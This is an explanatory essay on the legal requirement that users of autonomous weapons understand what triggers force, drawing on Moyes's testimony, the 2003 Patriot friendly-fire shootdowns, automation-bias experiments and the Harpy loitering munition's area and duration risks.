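# AI in autonomous weapons and the requirement that users understand what triggers force

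## The position and the terms it rests on

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, uses sensor data to determine which target to strike, when and where, without a person deciding on that strike. Landmines, naval mines, certain torpedoes and the systems that shoot down incoming missiles all work this way. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the operator of such a weapon may not know precisely which target it will strike, when or where.

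States have discussed rules for autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that also covers mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In November 2026 they gave themselves two more years to develop an instrument and left open whether it will be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Campaigners mostly favour a two-tier approach, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict the design and use of all others. Human Rights Watch called for this approach in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), joined by Amnesty International and the coalition Stop Killer Robots.

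Richard Moyes argues that users must understand a weapon system, and "what will trigger an application of force" by it, well enough to make reasonable judgements about the likely outcome in a specific setting. Moyes worked in landmine clearance before he came to run Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation concerned with weapons law, and in 2023 he also coordinated Stop Killer Robots. He set out this position on 8 June of that year in evidence to the House of Lords' Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee (2023). Lord Sarfraz asked him whether AI might turn a landmine into a smarter and safer weapon (Question 112 in the transcript). Moyes replied that the states that outlawed anti-personnel mines had already rejected similar arguments, but added that he was not arguing for "a complete removal of AI capabilities" from weapons.

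He worried about two uses of AI in weapons. The weapon's description of its targets might be too complex for the operator to effectively understand, or it might change after the operator has put the weapon into use. He treated these as versions of the same problem, and his concern was legal. The laws of war bind people, so the user must weigh the expected civilian harm against the military gain before an attack and answer for what happens afterwards. A user who cannot foresee what the weapon will do cannot make that judgment. Later in the session he proposed writing into international law the requirement that users understand what triggers force. He thought it would last because it describes what a person must be able to do and doesn't mention any particular kind of computer.

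The requirement depends heavily on the word "sufficiently", which Moyes included nearly every time he stated it. He did not tell the committee how much understanding is enough, though he complained that existing law has no benchmark either.

### Applying force to a "what"

Moyes had worked out the mechanics four years earlier in *Target profiles*, a discussion paper for Article 36. His model has three steps, which he calls sensor, analysis and force. Sensors produce data about the surroundings. A machine checks the data against a set of conditions. If the data meet them, the weapon applies force at that time and place. A commander starts the process and sets some limits on how long and how far it runs, but nobody looks at the sensor data while it is running.

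A target profile is the set of conditions under which a weapon applies force, and the trigger is whatever in the surroundings satisfies them. Existing weapons use profiles based on weight (many landmines), the shape of a heat source (some anti-tank munitions), the sound of a ship (some torpedoes) or a radar signature (missile defence).

Compare an artillery shell. The gunner's side believes that an enemy position lies at certain coordinates, and the crew fires at those coordinates now. In Moyes's terms they apply force to a "where and when". The thing they want to hit can be anything at all, provided they can locate it, and the shell needs no description of it. Plenty can still go wrong: the intelligence may be bad, or the shell may fall short. A computer may even do the aiming. But a person has chosen that place and that moment. With a sensor-driven weapon the commander applies force to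 a "what", and learns the place and the moment when the explosion comes. (Moyes credits this contrast to remarks that the political scientist Heather Roff made in Geneva in 2016.)

Some guided missiles fall between these. A person picks out one particular object or radar signal, and sensors then guide the missile to it. Moyes puts these weapons in a separate category from autonomous ones because a person chose the object, even though no one fixed the exact time and place of impact.

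Armed forces have good reasons to want weapons that strike whatever matches a target profile. Such weapons let them hit targets whose location they do not know, react faster than a crew could, and maintain a threat for hours or years. The weapons may also strike more precisely and with less explosive. All of these advantages depend on the profile, and Moyes traces the problems with these weapons to it as well.

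Suppose an anti-personnel mine detonates when more than 10 kg bears on it. The sensor is a pressure plate, the analysis is the compression of a spring, and the force is the blast. This profile is so clear that a recruit could learn it in a minute. But the mine's designers meant it for enemy soldiers, and a civilian, a cow or a car also weighs more than 10 kg. These are false matches, objects that satisfy the profile without being intended targets. The spring works as designed in every one of these cases, but weight does not reliably identify an enemy. Moyes argues that every profile only approximates somebody's intent. The longer a weapon stays active and the more things it encounters, the more likely it is to injure someone who was not an intended target.

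Raising the threshold helps up to a point. An anti-vehicle mine might need 150 kg, which rules out most people on foot. But Moyes cites 2001 research by sports scientists at Loughborough University, done for a report by the British organisation Landmine Action, which found that a skipping child can quite easily press down harder than that. An engineer could know the 150 kg figure without realising that a child could set off the mine.

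Moyes concedes that a commander need not know the sensor values at which a weapon fires. But he thinks the commander needs to know which objects produce those values in practice, including false matches, and that the people who test the weapon have to find this out and pass it on. His example is a munition that homes in on the heat of vehicle engines. Testers who try it only on armoured vehicles, and then tell a commander that it targets armoured vehicles, have misinformed the commander, because a bus has a hot engine too. Suppose, using invented numbers, that two military and eight civilian vehicles have their engines running and the munition strikes one of the ten at random. The chance of hitting a military vehicle is then one in five, however well the sensor performs. A commander who knows this can save the munition for a place with no civilian traffic.

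Understanding a trigger matters because it lets the user keep the wrong things away from it. This has proved hard to sustain with mines. One rule under the Geneva convention requires armies to mark, fence and monitor certain minefields to keep civilians out, but fences decay and the soldiers watching them sometimes have to flee, while the mines remain active. Understanding the trigger is not enough to make a weapon acceptable, and Moyes has never claimed that it is.

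### Autonomy without AI, and AI without autonomy

The spring-loaded mine contains no AI, but it is an autonomous weapon on the definition used here. A drone that uses AI to keep a camera or a warhead pointed at a vehicle is not autonomous in that use if its pilot chose the vehicle. Article 36's *Considerations on the development of an international legal instrument on autonomous weapons* (2024), a submission to the UN Secretary-General, describes an armed drone that is an ordinary weapon when a human operator directs it against a specific target, but becomes part of an autonomous weapon system when an outside computer and sensors supply its targets. Inspecting the aircraft is therefore not enough to tell which it is.

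Not everyone draws the boundary here. Taddeo and Blanchard (2022), in *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, went through twelve official definitions and found them pulling in different directions. Their own definition excludes the landmine. A mine, they argue, merely reacts to a cause, which makes it automatic. An autonomous system pursues a goal and can change its own internal state without another agent directly intervening. (It need not learn anything; they allow that a system following fixed rules can qualify.)

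This may well be right as an account of what computer scientists mean by autonomy, but it matters less for the question of triggers. Commanders need to know what will set off a weapon, whether it is a mine or something far more sophisticated. In 2019 Moyes set aside the distinction between "automatic" and "autonomous" as unnecessary for his argument, though he agreed that some systems are much more predictable than others. Setting a high bar for autonomy also lets a government promise never to build autonomous weapons without giving anything up, a problem Taddeo and Blanchard discuss well. Britain once reserved the term for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", and France for weapons that by its own account did not yet exist.

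AI matters to Moyes because it can make a target profile hard to explain. In machine learning, engineers fit a program's parameters to examples instead of writing its rules by hand. A profile built this way may depend on features that nobody can name, and it may falsely match things that look nothing like the intended target to a human. A recruit can learn the rule of the 10 kg spring, but it is much less obvious what anyone would tell the recruit about a machine-learned profile.

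### Where "meaningful human control" comes from

Moyes's demand rests on the broader idea of meaningful human control, which means that a person understands the weapon and the setting, and limits where, when and how the weapon applies force, well enough to make the legal judgements. The phrase came out of a dispute with the British Ministry of Defence. In a 2011 doctrine note, the ministry wrote that it would be "only a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire based on data from its own sensors. The ministry thought this would be "entirely legal" if someone could show that the controlling system assessed the legal principles appropriately, although it expected those principles to be very hard for a machine to apply.

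Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) called this a naive view of the law. It argued that weighing civilian deaths against military advantage is a moral judgement, and that the rules draw their authority from people who make that judgement while free to choose otherwise. Better software could not replace them. The organisation asked the government to commit to meaningful human control over individual attacks, which would require at least adequate information about the target area and about why any object had been identified as a target, a positive action by a person to start the attack, and accountability for the outcome. *Killer Robots* already tied lawful use to an understanding of what triggers a weapon. It noted that ships' anti-missile guns and some anti-tank munitions select what they strike, and that the case for their legality depends on an operator who understands how the sensor works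 and controls where and for how long it operates.

Article 36 (2016) later said it had coined the phrase, and UNIDIR, the UN's institute for disarmament research, also credits Article 36. Others used the phrase slightly differently. Human Rights Watch (2016), for instance, used it to describe what a weapon lacks when it selects and engages targets by itself, whereas Article 36 had spoken of control over each attack.

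The fullest early account is *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing paper that Heather Roff and Moyes wrote for the Geneva meeting of April 2016. They derived the requirement from two premises. The first is that people broadly regard it as unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control whatsoever. The second is that someone who simply presses a "fire" button when a computer indicates it, without cognitive clarity or awareness, is not in substantive control. The second premise is more demanding because a person must not only be involved but also know what is going on, which includes understanding what triggers force.

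Roff and Moyes list four things that strengthen control: technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent; accurate information for the user about the aim, the technology and the setting; human action while that information is still current, with some possibility of intervening; and accountability. They acknowledge that the word "meaningful" mainly stands for work that governments have yet to do.

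Critics think a decade of talks has not settled what "meaningful human control" means. Holland Michel (2026), in *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, complains that some people take it to mean a hand on the trigger, while others think an engineer exercises control by coding part of the targeting years before the battle. The Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is “Meaningful Human Control” in LAWS Regulation?* concludes that the phrase has yet to provide a clear and enforceable standard. Roff herself, writing in the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Magnifying human confusion* after a 2024 conference in Vienna, recalls that Moyes privately called it a "political concept" for getting states to negotiate. She also insists that it meant processes and rules that people set up and answer for, and never physical control, which no archer has over an arrow in flight.

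These complaints are strong against the slogan but weaker against the sentence Moyes gave the Lords, because evaluators can roughly check whether operators meet its requirement. Evaluators can ask operators what will make the weapon fire, put a range of objects in front of the sensor, and compare the answers with the results. How accurate the answers must be is still an open question, but it is a smaller disagreement than whether control means pulling a trigger or writing code.

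### The law the user has to apply

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, sets three rules that the user must apply in an attack. The rule of distinction requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians, and military objects from civilian ones, and to attack only combatants and military objects. The rule of proportionality prohibits an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Nobody can say in general how much harm is excessive, which is why Article 36 spoke of moral judgement. The rule of precautions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to take constant care to spare civilians, and to do everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful.

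Every one of these rules requires a forecast. A commander who fires at coordinates forecasts what lies there, while one who releases a weapon with a target profile has to forecast what will match the profile across the whole area for as long as the weapon is active. Roff and Moyes stress that the law requires commanders to make these judgements for each attack, and they admit that nobody has fixed how large or how long one attack can be. If commanders may call a week of strikes across a province one attack, they can cover all of it with a single judgement at the start, knowing very little about most of the places the weapon will strike.

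Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, from which Moyes's organisation takes its name, obliges states to review each new weapon, means or method of warfare and determine whether international law prohibits its use. Ministry of Defence witnesses had told the Lords committee that these reviews were among Britain's guardrails. Moyes supports reviews but thinks they cannot currently serve that purpose. Reviewers assess a weapon against existing law, which contains no express duty to understand what triggers a weapon or to limit the area and duration of its operation. Lord Browne, a member of the committee, said that only eight countries appeared to carry out reviews, and the roboticist Noel Sharkey, testifying beside Moyes, put the number capable of doing so at about twelve. Britain publishes no information about its own reviews.

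### Three tests and two rival views

What Moyes wants added to the law comes down to two duties on users and one prohibition, and Article 36 repeated them to the UN in 2024. Put as questions, they can be asked of any weapon:

1. Does the user understand what will trigger it, false matches included?
2. Are the area and the duration of its operation limited, so that what the user knew about the setting at the start still holds when the weapon fires?
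3. Is the target a person?

In Article 36's view, missile defence does well on all three, because its crews can know what makes it fire, they control where and for how long it is switched on, and it targets missiles. The anti-personnel mine does badly, because it is meant to target people and its user knows what sets it off but not who will be walking there in five years.

Understanding and limits come in degrees, and more of one can make up for less of the other. A crude profile that matches any hot engine may be tolerable for an hour over a desert that is empty except for an enemy column, but intolerable in a town. The ban on targeting people allows no such trade-off. Moyes told the Lords that the two duties arguably spell out what the law already implies, whereas the ban is a precaution that society would adopt because it objects to machines processing human beings for death. He objects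 to profiles that pick out people as such, which does not rule out a strike on a tank that kills people.

Two opposing views both reject this scheme. The first is that good performance is enough. The ministry's 2011 note leaned toward this view, and Roff comes close to it in *Magnifying human confusion* when she calls it illogical to prefer an unguided mortar to a more accurate system merely because a human fired the mortar.

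The opposite view is that no machine should select targets, however well it performs. IBTimes UK's *Rage Against The Machines* quotes Thomas Nash, then director of Article 36, telling reporters in 2013 that giving a machine the power to decide who lives or dies "crosses a fundamental moral line". Sharkey also objects to delegating the decision to kill, but even he accepts guns that shoot down mortar shells, so few people seem to hold the view without an exception for targets that are objects.

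Moyes's view of weapons that target people is close to Sharkey's. On other targets, he mainly disagrees with those who think good performance is enough to justify using a weapon. Suppose a weapon makes fewer mistakes in trials than any human crew, but nobody can tell what causes the mistakes it does make. If performance is enough, an army should use it. Moyes would have to reject it, because a commander must judge a particular attack on a particular village, and a low average error rate on a test range doesn't show which things in that village will trigger the weapon.

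## Patriot missile defence in 2003 and a rule its users misread

Critics accept missile defence more readily than any other kind of autonomous weapon. Its target profile describes the radar signature and flight path of an incoming weapon. Article 36 lists Israel's Iron Dome, the Aegis system on American warships, and C-RAM, which shoots down rockets and mortar shells. Some governments had worried that a treaty would outlaw these systems. Article 36 answered that a treaty should regulate them, and that armed forces already use them in the way it would require. In its view, crews can understand and limit such systems, which do not target people. Moyes had told the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee in 2023 that missile defence works "in an effectively controlled manner".

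During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US Army's Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three aircrew, even though little else in the sky flies like a missile. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed the system's performance afterwards. Patriot's task in Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles. It had no assigned role against aircraft, though it could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar transmissions such as Patriot's.

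Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, explains that the system has two modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the engagement, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. (John Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s.)

### The Tornado

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The pilot and navigator died instantly. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British board of inquiry's findings.

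The Tornado was the second of a pair, and its pilot had just begun to descend. A nearby Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile was coming straight at them. The software had classified the aircraft by its flight profile and other characteristics. The Cove, an Australian Army website, lists speed, range, altitude and angle of descent among these characteristics. The classification criteria were very broad because the programmers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and a Tornado coming in to land met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

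The crew then checked whether the object was friendly. Military aircraft carry a device called IFF, for "identification friend or foe", which answers a radio signal with a code. The battery could check for an encrypted code called Mode 4, but the Tornado did not reply. The board concluded that the aircraft's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. Ground staff had tested Mode 4 before the engines started and found it working. All coalition aircraft over Iraq also used the unencrypted Mode 1, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes into this battery.

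The crew's IFF check was weaker confirmation of the computer's classification than it seems, because a missing reply was already one of the characteristics by which the software identified hostile missiles. Other units that could see more of the airspace would have provided a better check, but the battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, and the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working on its own. The board thought that a wider view of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF.

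The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire at the Tornado, and they fired. FlightGlobal reports that they were monitoring up to 50 tracks at the time. If they had waited, the Tornado's flight path would have changed, and the software would probably have reclassified it.

US Central Command found that the Patriot crew had followed their procedures and fired in "perceived self-defense", according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board listed eight contributory factors, including the rules of engagement and the route the Tornado had been told to fly. Planners might have chosen another route if they had considered where the batteries stood and how far their missiles reached.

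The strike was not strictly autonomous, because the crew decided to launch. But they had little information except the output of a target profile, which programmers had written by hand and which did not change during the war. A crew member could have correctly explained that the symbol meant the system had detected an anti-radiation missile heading for the battery. But the crew also needed to know that a friendly jet descending towards them with a failed IFF would produce the same symbol. The board described them as fully trained, but their training had focused on generic threats rather than on recognising false alarms. Moyes's complaint about the testers who left out the bus also applies here.

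False alarms mattered more in Iraq than they would have in the war Patriot's designers had in mind. The Defense Science Board counted nine engagements of ballistic missiles amid some 41,000 coalition sorties, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. If, hypothetically, the software mistook one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, and nearly a third of all alarms would be friendly aircraft. In a mass missile attack with few friendly aircraft about, the same software's alarms would almost always be right. Operators therefore need to know what else is flying, as well as the profile, to judge how far to trust the screen.

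The Defense Science Board nonetheless judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. The batteries engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they defended. Eight of the engagements clearly succeeded and the ninth probably did, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. Someone who thinks good performance is enough could accept the system on this record, and the argument is serious because nobody knows how many soldiers those missiles would have killed. But by Hawley's count two of Patriot's eleven engagements hit friendly aircraft, and success against real missiles did not help a crew judge whether the next symbol was a real missile.

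### The F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before any launch. They left batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that no launcher could fire until someone returned it to ready.

On 2 April Lieutenant Nathan White was flying a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala, CBS News reported. The Patriot system displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready". He meant the batteries to prepare, but they were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. Patriot's newer interceptor, the PAC-3, switches on its own seeker as it approaches the target. There was no missile for the seeker to find, but White's aircraft was nearby, and the interceptor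 destroyed it and killed him.

Interference had matched the computer's profile for a ballistic missile, and the F/A-18 then matched whatever profile the interceptor's seeker used. The director could have known both profiles and still given the same order, because he either did not know or did not remember that, in this mode, making a launcher ready amounted to permission to fire. Understanding what triggers force therefore has to include knowing which mode a weapon is in and what each command does in that mode.

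An Army board later recommended a reprimand for the director because he had not stopped the engagement after launch. Hawley considered this unfair and an example of hindsight. He thought the crews in both incidents had done what the Army trained them to do.

### Automation bias

People sometimes accept a machine's output without checking it, even when they have evidence against it. Psychologists call this automation bias. It can lead people to act on a wrong recommendation, or to do nothing because no alarm has sounded.

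*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports an experiment on how future army officers use advice when identifying aircraft. In May 2025, the researchers asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by wing taper, wing tips and tail shape. After five practice rounds, each cadet identified ten aircraft from partly obscured images, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, the cadet then received a recommendation and could keep or change the answer. The researchers randomly attributed the recommendation to an AI or a human analyst, described the source as extensively tested or still in testing, and varied whether the advice was right. They compared the cadets with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under, from nine countries, who did the same task in 2022.

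The cadets changed 6.5% of their answers and the public 11.6%. (A summary table in the paper gives higher rates, 14% and 23%.) Whether the advice came from an AI or a human made little difference to the cadets, but they changed 8.5% of their answers when the researchers described the source as extensively tested and 4.6% when they described it as still in testing. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated than the public's. They suspect military training is the reason but say they cannot prove it.

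A simpler explanation for at least part of the gap is that the public had more reason to take advice. They got 52% right in the practice rounds, which is close to guessing between two options, while the cadets got 77%. Changing an answer is also not in itself a sign of bias, because the advice was often correct. The effect of the description is more relevant to Patriot. Both descriptions were used with right and wrong advice, so they did not show which advice was correct, yet the choice of description nearly doubled the rate at which the cadets gave way. Patriot crews had received a stronger message of the same kind, since both the British board and the Defense Science Board found that they had been trained to trust the system.

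Bad advice can do far more damage than these switching rates suggest. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a rating that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten ratings were correct, to build confidence, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. With wrong ratings, the share of mammograms assessed correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones, even though they all had the image in front of them.

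Other research finds less automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found it in nine studies and not in four. The evidence was much weaker where experts did their own kind of work, perhaps because online participants paid by the task have little reason to check anything. None of these experiments put anyone under fire, so the size of the effect in a Patriot battery is unknown.

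Telling crews to distrust the machine does not solve the problem. In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's crew had rejected a correct identification by the Aegis system.

### Training, doctrine and the interface

Defenders of missile defence can reply, with good evidence, that the fault in 2003 lay with training, doctrine and the interface, not the weapon itself. The Defense Science Board found that Patriot's operating philosophy, displays and software were poorly suited to the conditions in Iraq. Hawley traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s American system built to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was little else to hit. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use that mode. It dropped that instruction after the 1991 Gulf War, in which Patriot used the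 mode against Iraqi ballistic missiles, and then cut the training and experience of its crews. Hawley had warned of the dangers in a 1992 paper, and an investigator who read it after the shootdowns told him that it had predicted everything.

This reply is mostly right, but it supports Moyes's requirement, because users come to understand a weapon through training, doctrine and displays. Article 36 claims only that crews *can* use missile defence with proper control. Whether a particular crew does so depends on its preparation, the mode it uses and the airspace around it, so a government cannot settle the question for all Patriot batteries by inspecting the hardware.

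Hawley thinks people are very poor at watching an automated system for hours and then stepping in correctly within a minute, and that no one should expect them to do it reliably. If he is right, a last-moment veto offers little protection, and most of the control has to come from what people know and decide before they switch the system on. Beforehand, they can narrow the classification criteria, choose the mode and keep friendly aircraft out of the way.

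After the incidents of 2003, the Air Force first took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in force. Such restrictions are risky because a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for a crew to ask permission. The Army added more oversight of engagement decisions, included incidents like those of 2003 in its training and taught operators how to question a classification. Britain began modifying the Tornado so that the cockpit would warn of every kind of IFF failure. But the Army did not lengthen training much, and crews still moved on before they became truly proficient. Similar mistakes still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script.

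In December 2024, during combat in the Red Sea, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 it had mistaken for an anti-ship missile. Navy investigators criticised the lack of joint training between the cruiser and the rest of its strike group. The captain had "low situational awareness" and his team could not help him regain it, according to the investigation quoted in Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

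None of the explanations for the 2003 shootdowns involves machine learning. People wrote Patriot's criteria and could read them, yet the crews still did not know what would match them. A rule that restricted only AI would therefore not have applied to either incident. Hand-written criteria have the advantage of being easier to inspect than a profile built by machine learning. After the Tornado was lost, the board could read the criteria and conclude that they were too broad, though this helps the next crew only if someone tells them.

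## Harpy and Harop, a narrow trigger over a wide area

Harpy, an Israeli weapon that attacks air-defence radars, has a trigger that its users can understand far more easily than Patriot's, whose criteria covered more objects than its crews realised. Harpy strikes only where it detects the signal of a known hostile radar. But its users send it to search a large area without knowing which transmitter it will find or what is near that transmitter.

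Harpy is a loitering munition, an unmanned aircraft that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, describes the sequence in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), using the account of the manufacturer, Israel Aerospace Industries. The crew programs a loitering area before launch. Harpy flies there and circles while its receiver picks up radar emissions and software compares their signatures with a stored library of known air-defence systems. When one matches, Harpy dives at the transmitter without a person confirming the match. If the radar stops transmitting before impact, Harpy breaks off the attack.

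Harpy can search for 2.5 hours and travel more than 300 miles (about 480 km) after launch, according to a 2021 Brookings Institution article by Kelsey Atherton that Sari cites. Atherton contrasts it with the American HARM missile, which a person directs and which has only a short flight to find its radar. A crew can launch Harpy without intelligence on the target's location, which is much of its military value because air-defence crews move their radars and switch them off to survive.

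Harop, from the same manufacturer, can also home in on radar emissions by itself, but it has a camera and a data link too. When an operator controls it, the operator watches the video, picks the target and can call off the dive. In that mode, Harop is not an autonomous weapon under the definition used here. As with Patriot, the classification depends on the mode.

Moyes told the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee that Harop, in its mode without an operator, might fly over an area for a long time, looking for anything that matched its target profile. He placed it and other loitering munitions "on the boundaries of what we would consider to be acceptable". He thought such a weapon becomes harder for users to predict as the area grows, the flight gets longer and the target profile gets more complex, and he would prohibit any weapon whose area and duration nobody can limit.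 Harpy's target profile, a library of radar signatures, is fairly simple, so most of the worry about it concerns area and time.

### What a radar signal leaves out

At the same session, Sharkey objected to radar-seeking loitering munitions in general. He said their designers assume that the radar belongs to an anti-aircraft installation, but it could be on a hospital roof.

This objection covers two cases. In the first, the transmitter has nothing to do with the enemy's air defences, so the match is false, and a better library or receiver might prevent the strike. In the second, the transmitter is a real air-defence radar that somebody has put on a hospital. Better radar recognition would not protect the patients in that case, because the match is correct and the radar is the kind of object the user intended to hit.

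Sharkey gave the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee a second example, the German MANTIS, one of the anti-mortar guns he accepts. But he had read in the manufacturer's small print that the system could also work out where a shell came from, and he feared that an army might connect it to a weapon that automatically fires back. The trigger would be clear, since the weapon would respond to a mortar being fired, but the mortar might have been fired from the middle of a village.

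A commander could therefore fully understand what triggers Harpy and still be unable to judge whether a given strike would be lawful. The commander also needs to know what is in the search area, which gets harder as the area grows.

### How area and time change the risk

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is on average one false match to the library in every 500 square kilometres. A search of 50 square kilometres, a circle about 8 km across, would cover 0.1 false matches on average, while one of 2,000 square kilometres, a circle about 50 km across, would cover 4.

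If false matches occur independently and at a constant average rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−m), where m is the average number. That chance is about 10% for the small area and 98% for the large one, although the sensor, the library and the user's understanding of the trigger are the same in both.

Even when the search area contains false matches, Harpy might find the real target first. Suppose the area contains exactly one real radar, it is transmitting, and Harpy is equally likely to come across any of the matching objects first. With F false matches present, the chance of striking a wrong one is F/(F + 1). Averaged over the Poisson distribution, this gives 1 − (1 − e^(−m))/m, or about 5% in the small area and 75% in the large one. This result depends on there being only one real radar. If the number of real radars grew in proportion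 to the area, the chance of a wrong strike in the larger search would be much lower. But a commander who is hunting one radar and has little idea where it is has to order the larger search, and a weapon that needs no prior intelligence is most attractive for that job.

In a real landscape, radars cluster around airports, harbours and military bases, so a small search area near one of these could contain several false matches, while a large stretch of desert might contain none. An average rate for the whole country is a poor guide to either. The user needs information about the specific search area, which is much easier to get for 50 square kilometres than for 2,000.

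Limiting the number of strikes caps the damage but does not make the first strike more likely to hit the right object. Each Harpy destroys itself when it strikes, so one launch can cause at most one strike, whereas ten launches over the large area could destroy all four of the expected false matches.

The risk grows with time even if the boundaries don't change. Suppose new false matches appear in the small area at an average rate of 0.1 an hour, because vehicles arrive or someone switches on a radar that was off when planners surveyed the area. Over a 2.5-hour flight, the average number rises from 0.1 to 0.35, and the chance of meeting at least one rises from about 10% to about 30%. A real target can also move to different surroundings. An air-defence crew that was in an empty field at launch may have driven into a town an hour later, where its signal will still match the library.

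Harpy's automatic break-off responds to only one kind of change, a radar going silent. Narrowing the library would reduce false matches, but Article 36 points out that a very narrow profile may miss real targets whose signals don't fit it closely. The main safeguards are therefore limits on area and duration, and the Geneva draft has clauses on both.

### What counts as one attack

Lawyers disagree about whether existing law requires such limits. Bruun, Bo and Goussac (2023), in *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, examined the disagreement for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, using states' submissions to the Geneva talks and a November 2022 workshop with 27 legal experts. They found wide agreement that users must be able to reasonably foresee and limit a weapon's effects. Workshop participants thought users should know, among other things, which categories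 of object the weapon could strike in the area and period in which it operates, and how likely it was to misidentify a target. They did not agree on how much uncertainty the law allows.

Many of the rules apply to "an attack", so it matters how much one attack can include. Additional Protocol I defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary" and gives no maximum size or length. The United States has argued that firing a weapon once may be only part of an attack, and that merely activating a weapon may not be an attack. Some workshop participants held that every shot is an attack.

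A commander might launch ten Harpys over 2,000 square kilometres. On the American view, all ten strikes might belong to one attack, which the commander can assess as a whole. If every shot is a separate attack, each of the ten requires its own legal assessment and precautions, although nobody is watching when each Harpy dives. Sari cites the legal scholar Jonathan Kwik's point that this narrow reading would essentially rule out autonomous weapons. The broad reading is too permissive. Bruun and colleagues report Article 36's argument that an attack must have some boundaries, or the structure of the law breaks down.

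A related dispute concerns the ban on attacks that are not directed at "a specific military objective". Lawyers have traditionally taken this to mean one person or object that the attacker has identified, and Harpy users have not identified one at launch. Some experts at the workshop thought the phrase could also cover a class of objects, such as tanks. That reading would make Harpy lawful in principle, and it fits the American position that commanders may use an autonomous weapon against specific targets they did not know about when they activated it.

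Others replied that the law forbids attackers to treat separate military objectives as one. But the rule they cite concerns the bombardment of clearly separated objectives in a city, town, village or similar concentration of civilians. It would be relevant if Harpy searched over a suburb, but it does not obviously prevent an army from using it to hunt several radars across a desert. Even if a class of objects counts as a specific objective, the user has established only what the weapon will strike. Bruun and colleagues found experts divided on whether the user must also foresee when and where.

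There is more agreement about which classes of object are suitable targets. A tank or an air-defence radar is a military objective by nature, so its status does not depend on how it is being used, whereas a bridge or a public building may be a lawful target one day and not the next. Armed forces already use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians and often under human supervision, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). The ICRC worries that the limits on where these weapons may be used, and against what, are loosening. It has recommended that the Geneva instrument restrict them to military objectives by nature.

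Harpy would pass that test, and so would a Harpy strike on Sharkey's hospital if the radar on its roof were a real air-defence radar. The restriction helps a user know in advance that the object will be military, but not who will be near it.

### Verifying a target that nobody has chosen

The rule of precautions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target. Attackers who fire an artillery shell can do this beforehand because they have chosen the target, but with Harpy, the individual radar becomes the target only after launch.

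Sari argues that the duty to verify therefore cannot end at launch. He divides it into four tasks: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding whether the target is lawful, and confirming that the object about to be hit is the one that the information and decision concern, which he calls individuation. Individuation matters because the duty concerns particular objects, as national manuals and court decisions confirm. Someone can know that mobile rocket launchers are lawful targets without knowing whether the object on the sensor is a rocket launcher or a lorry.

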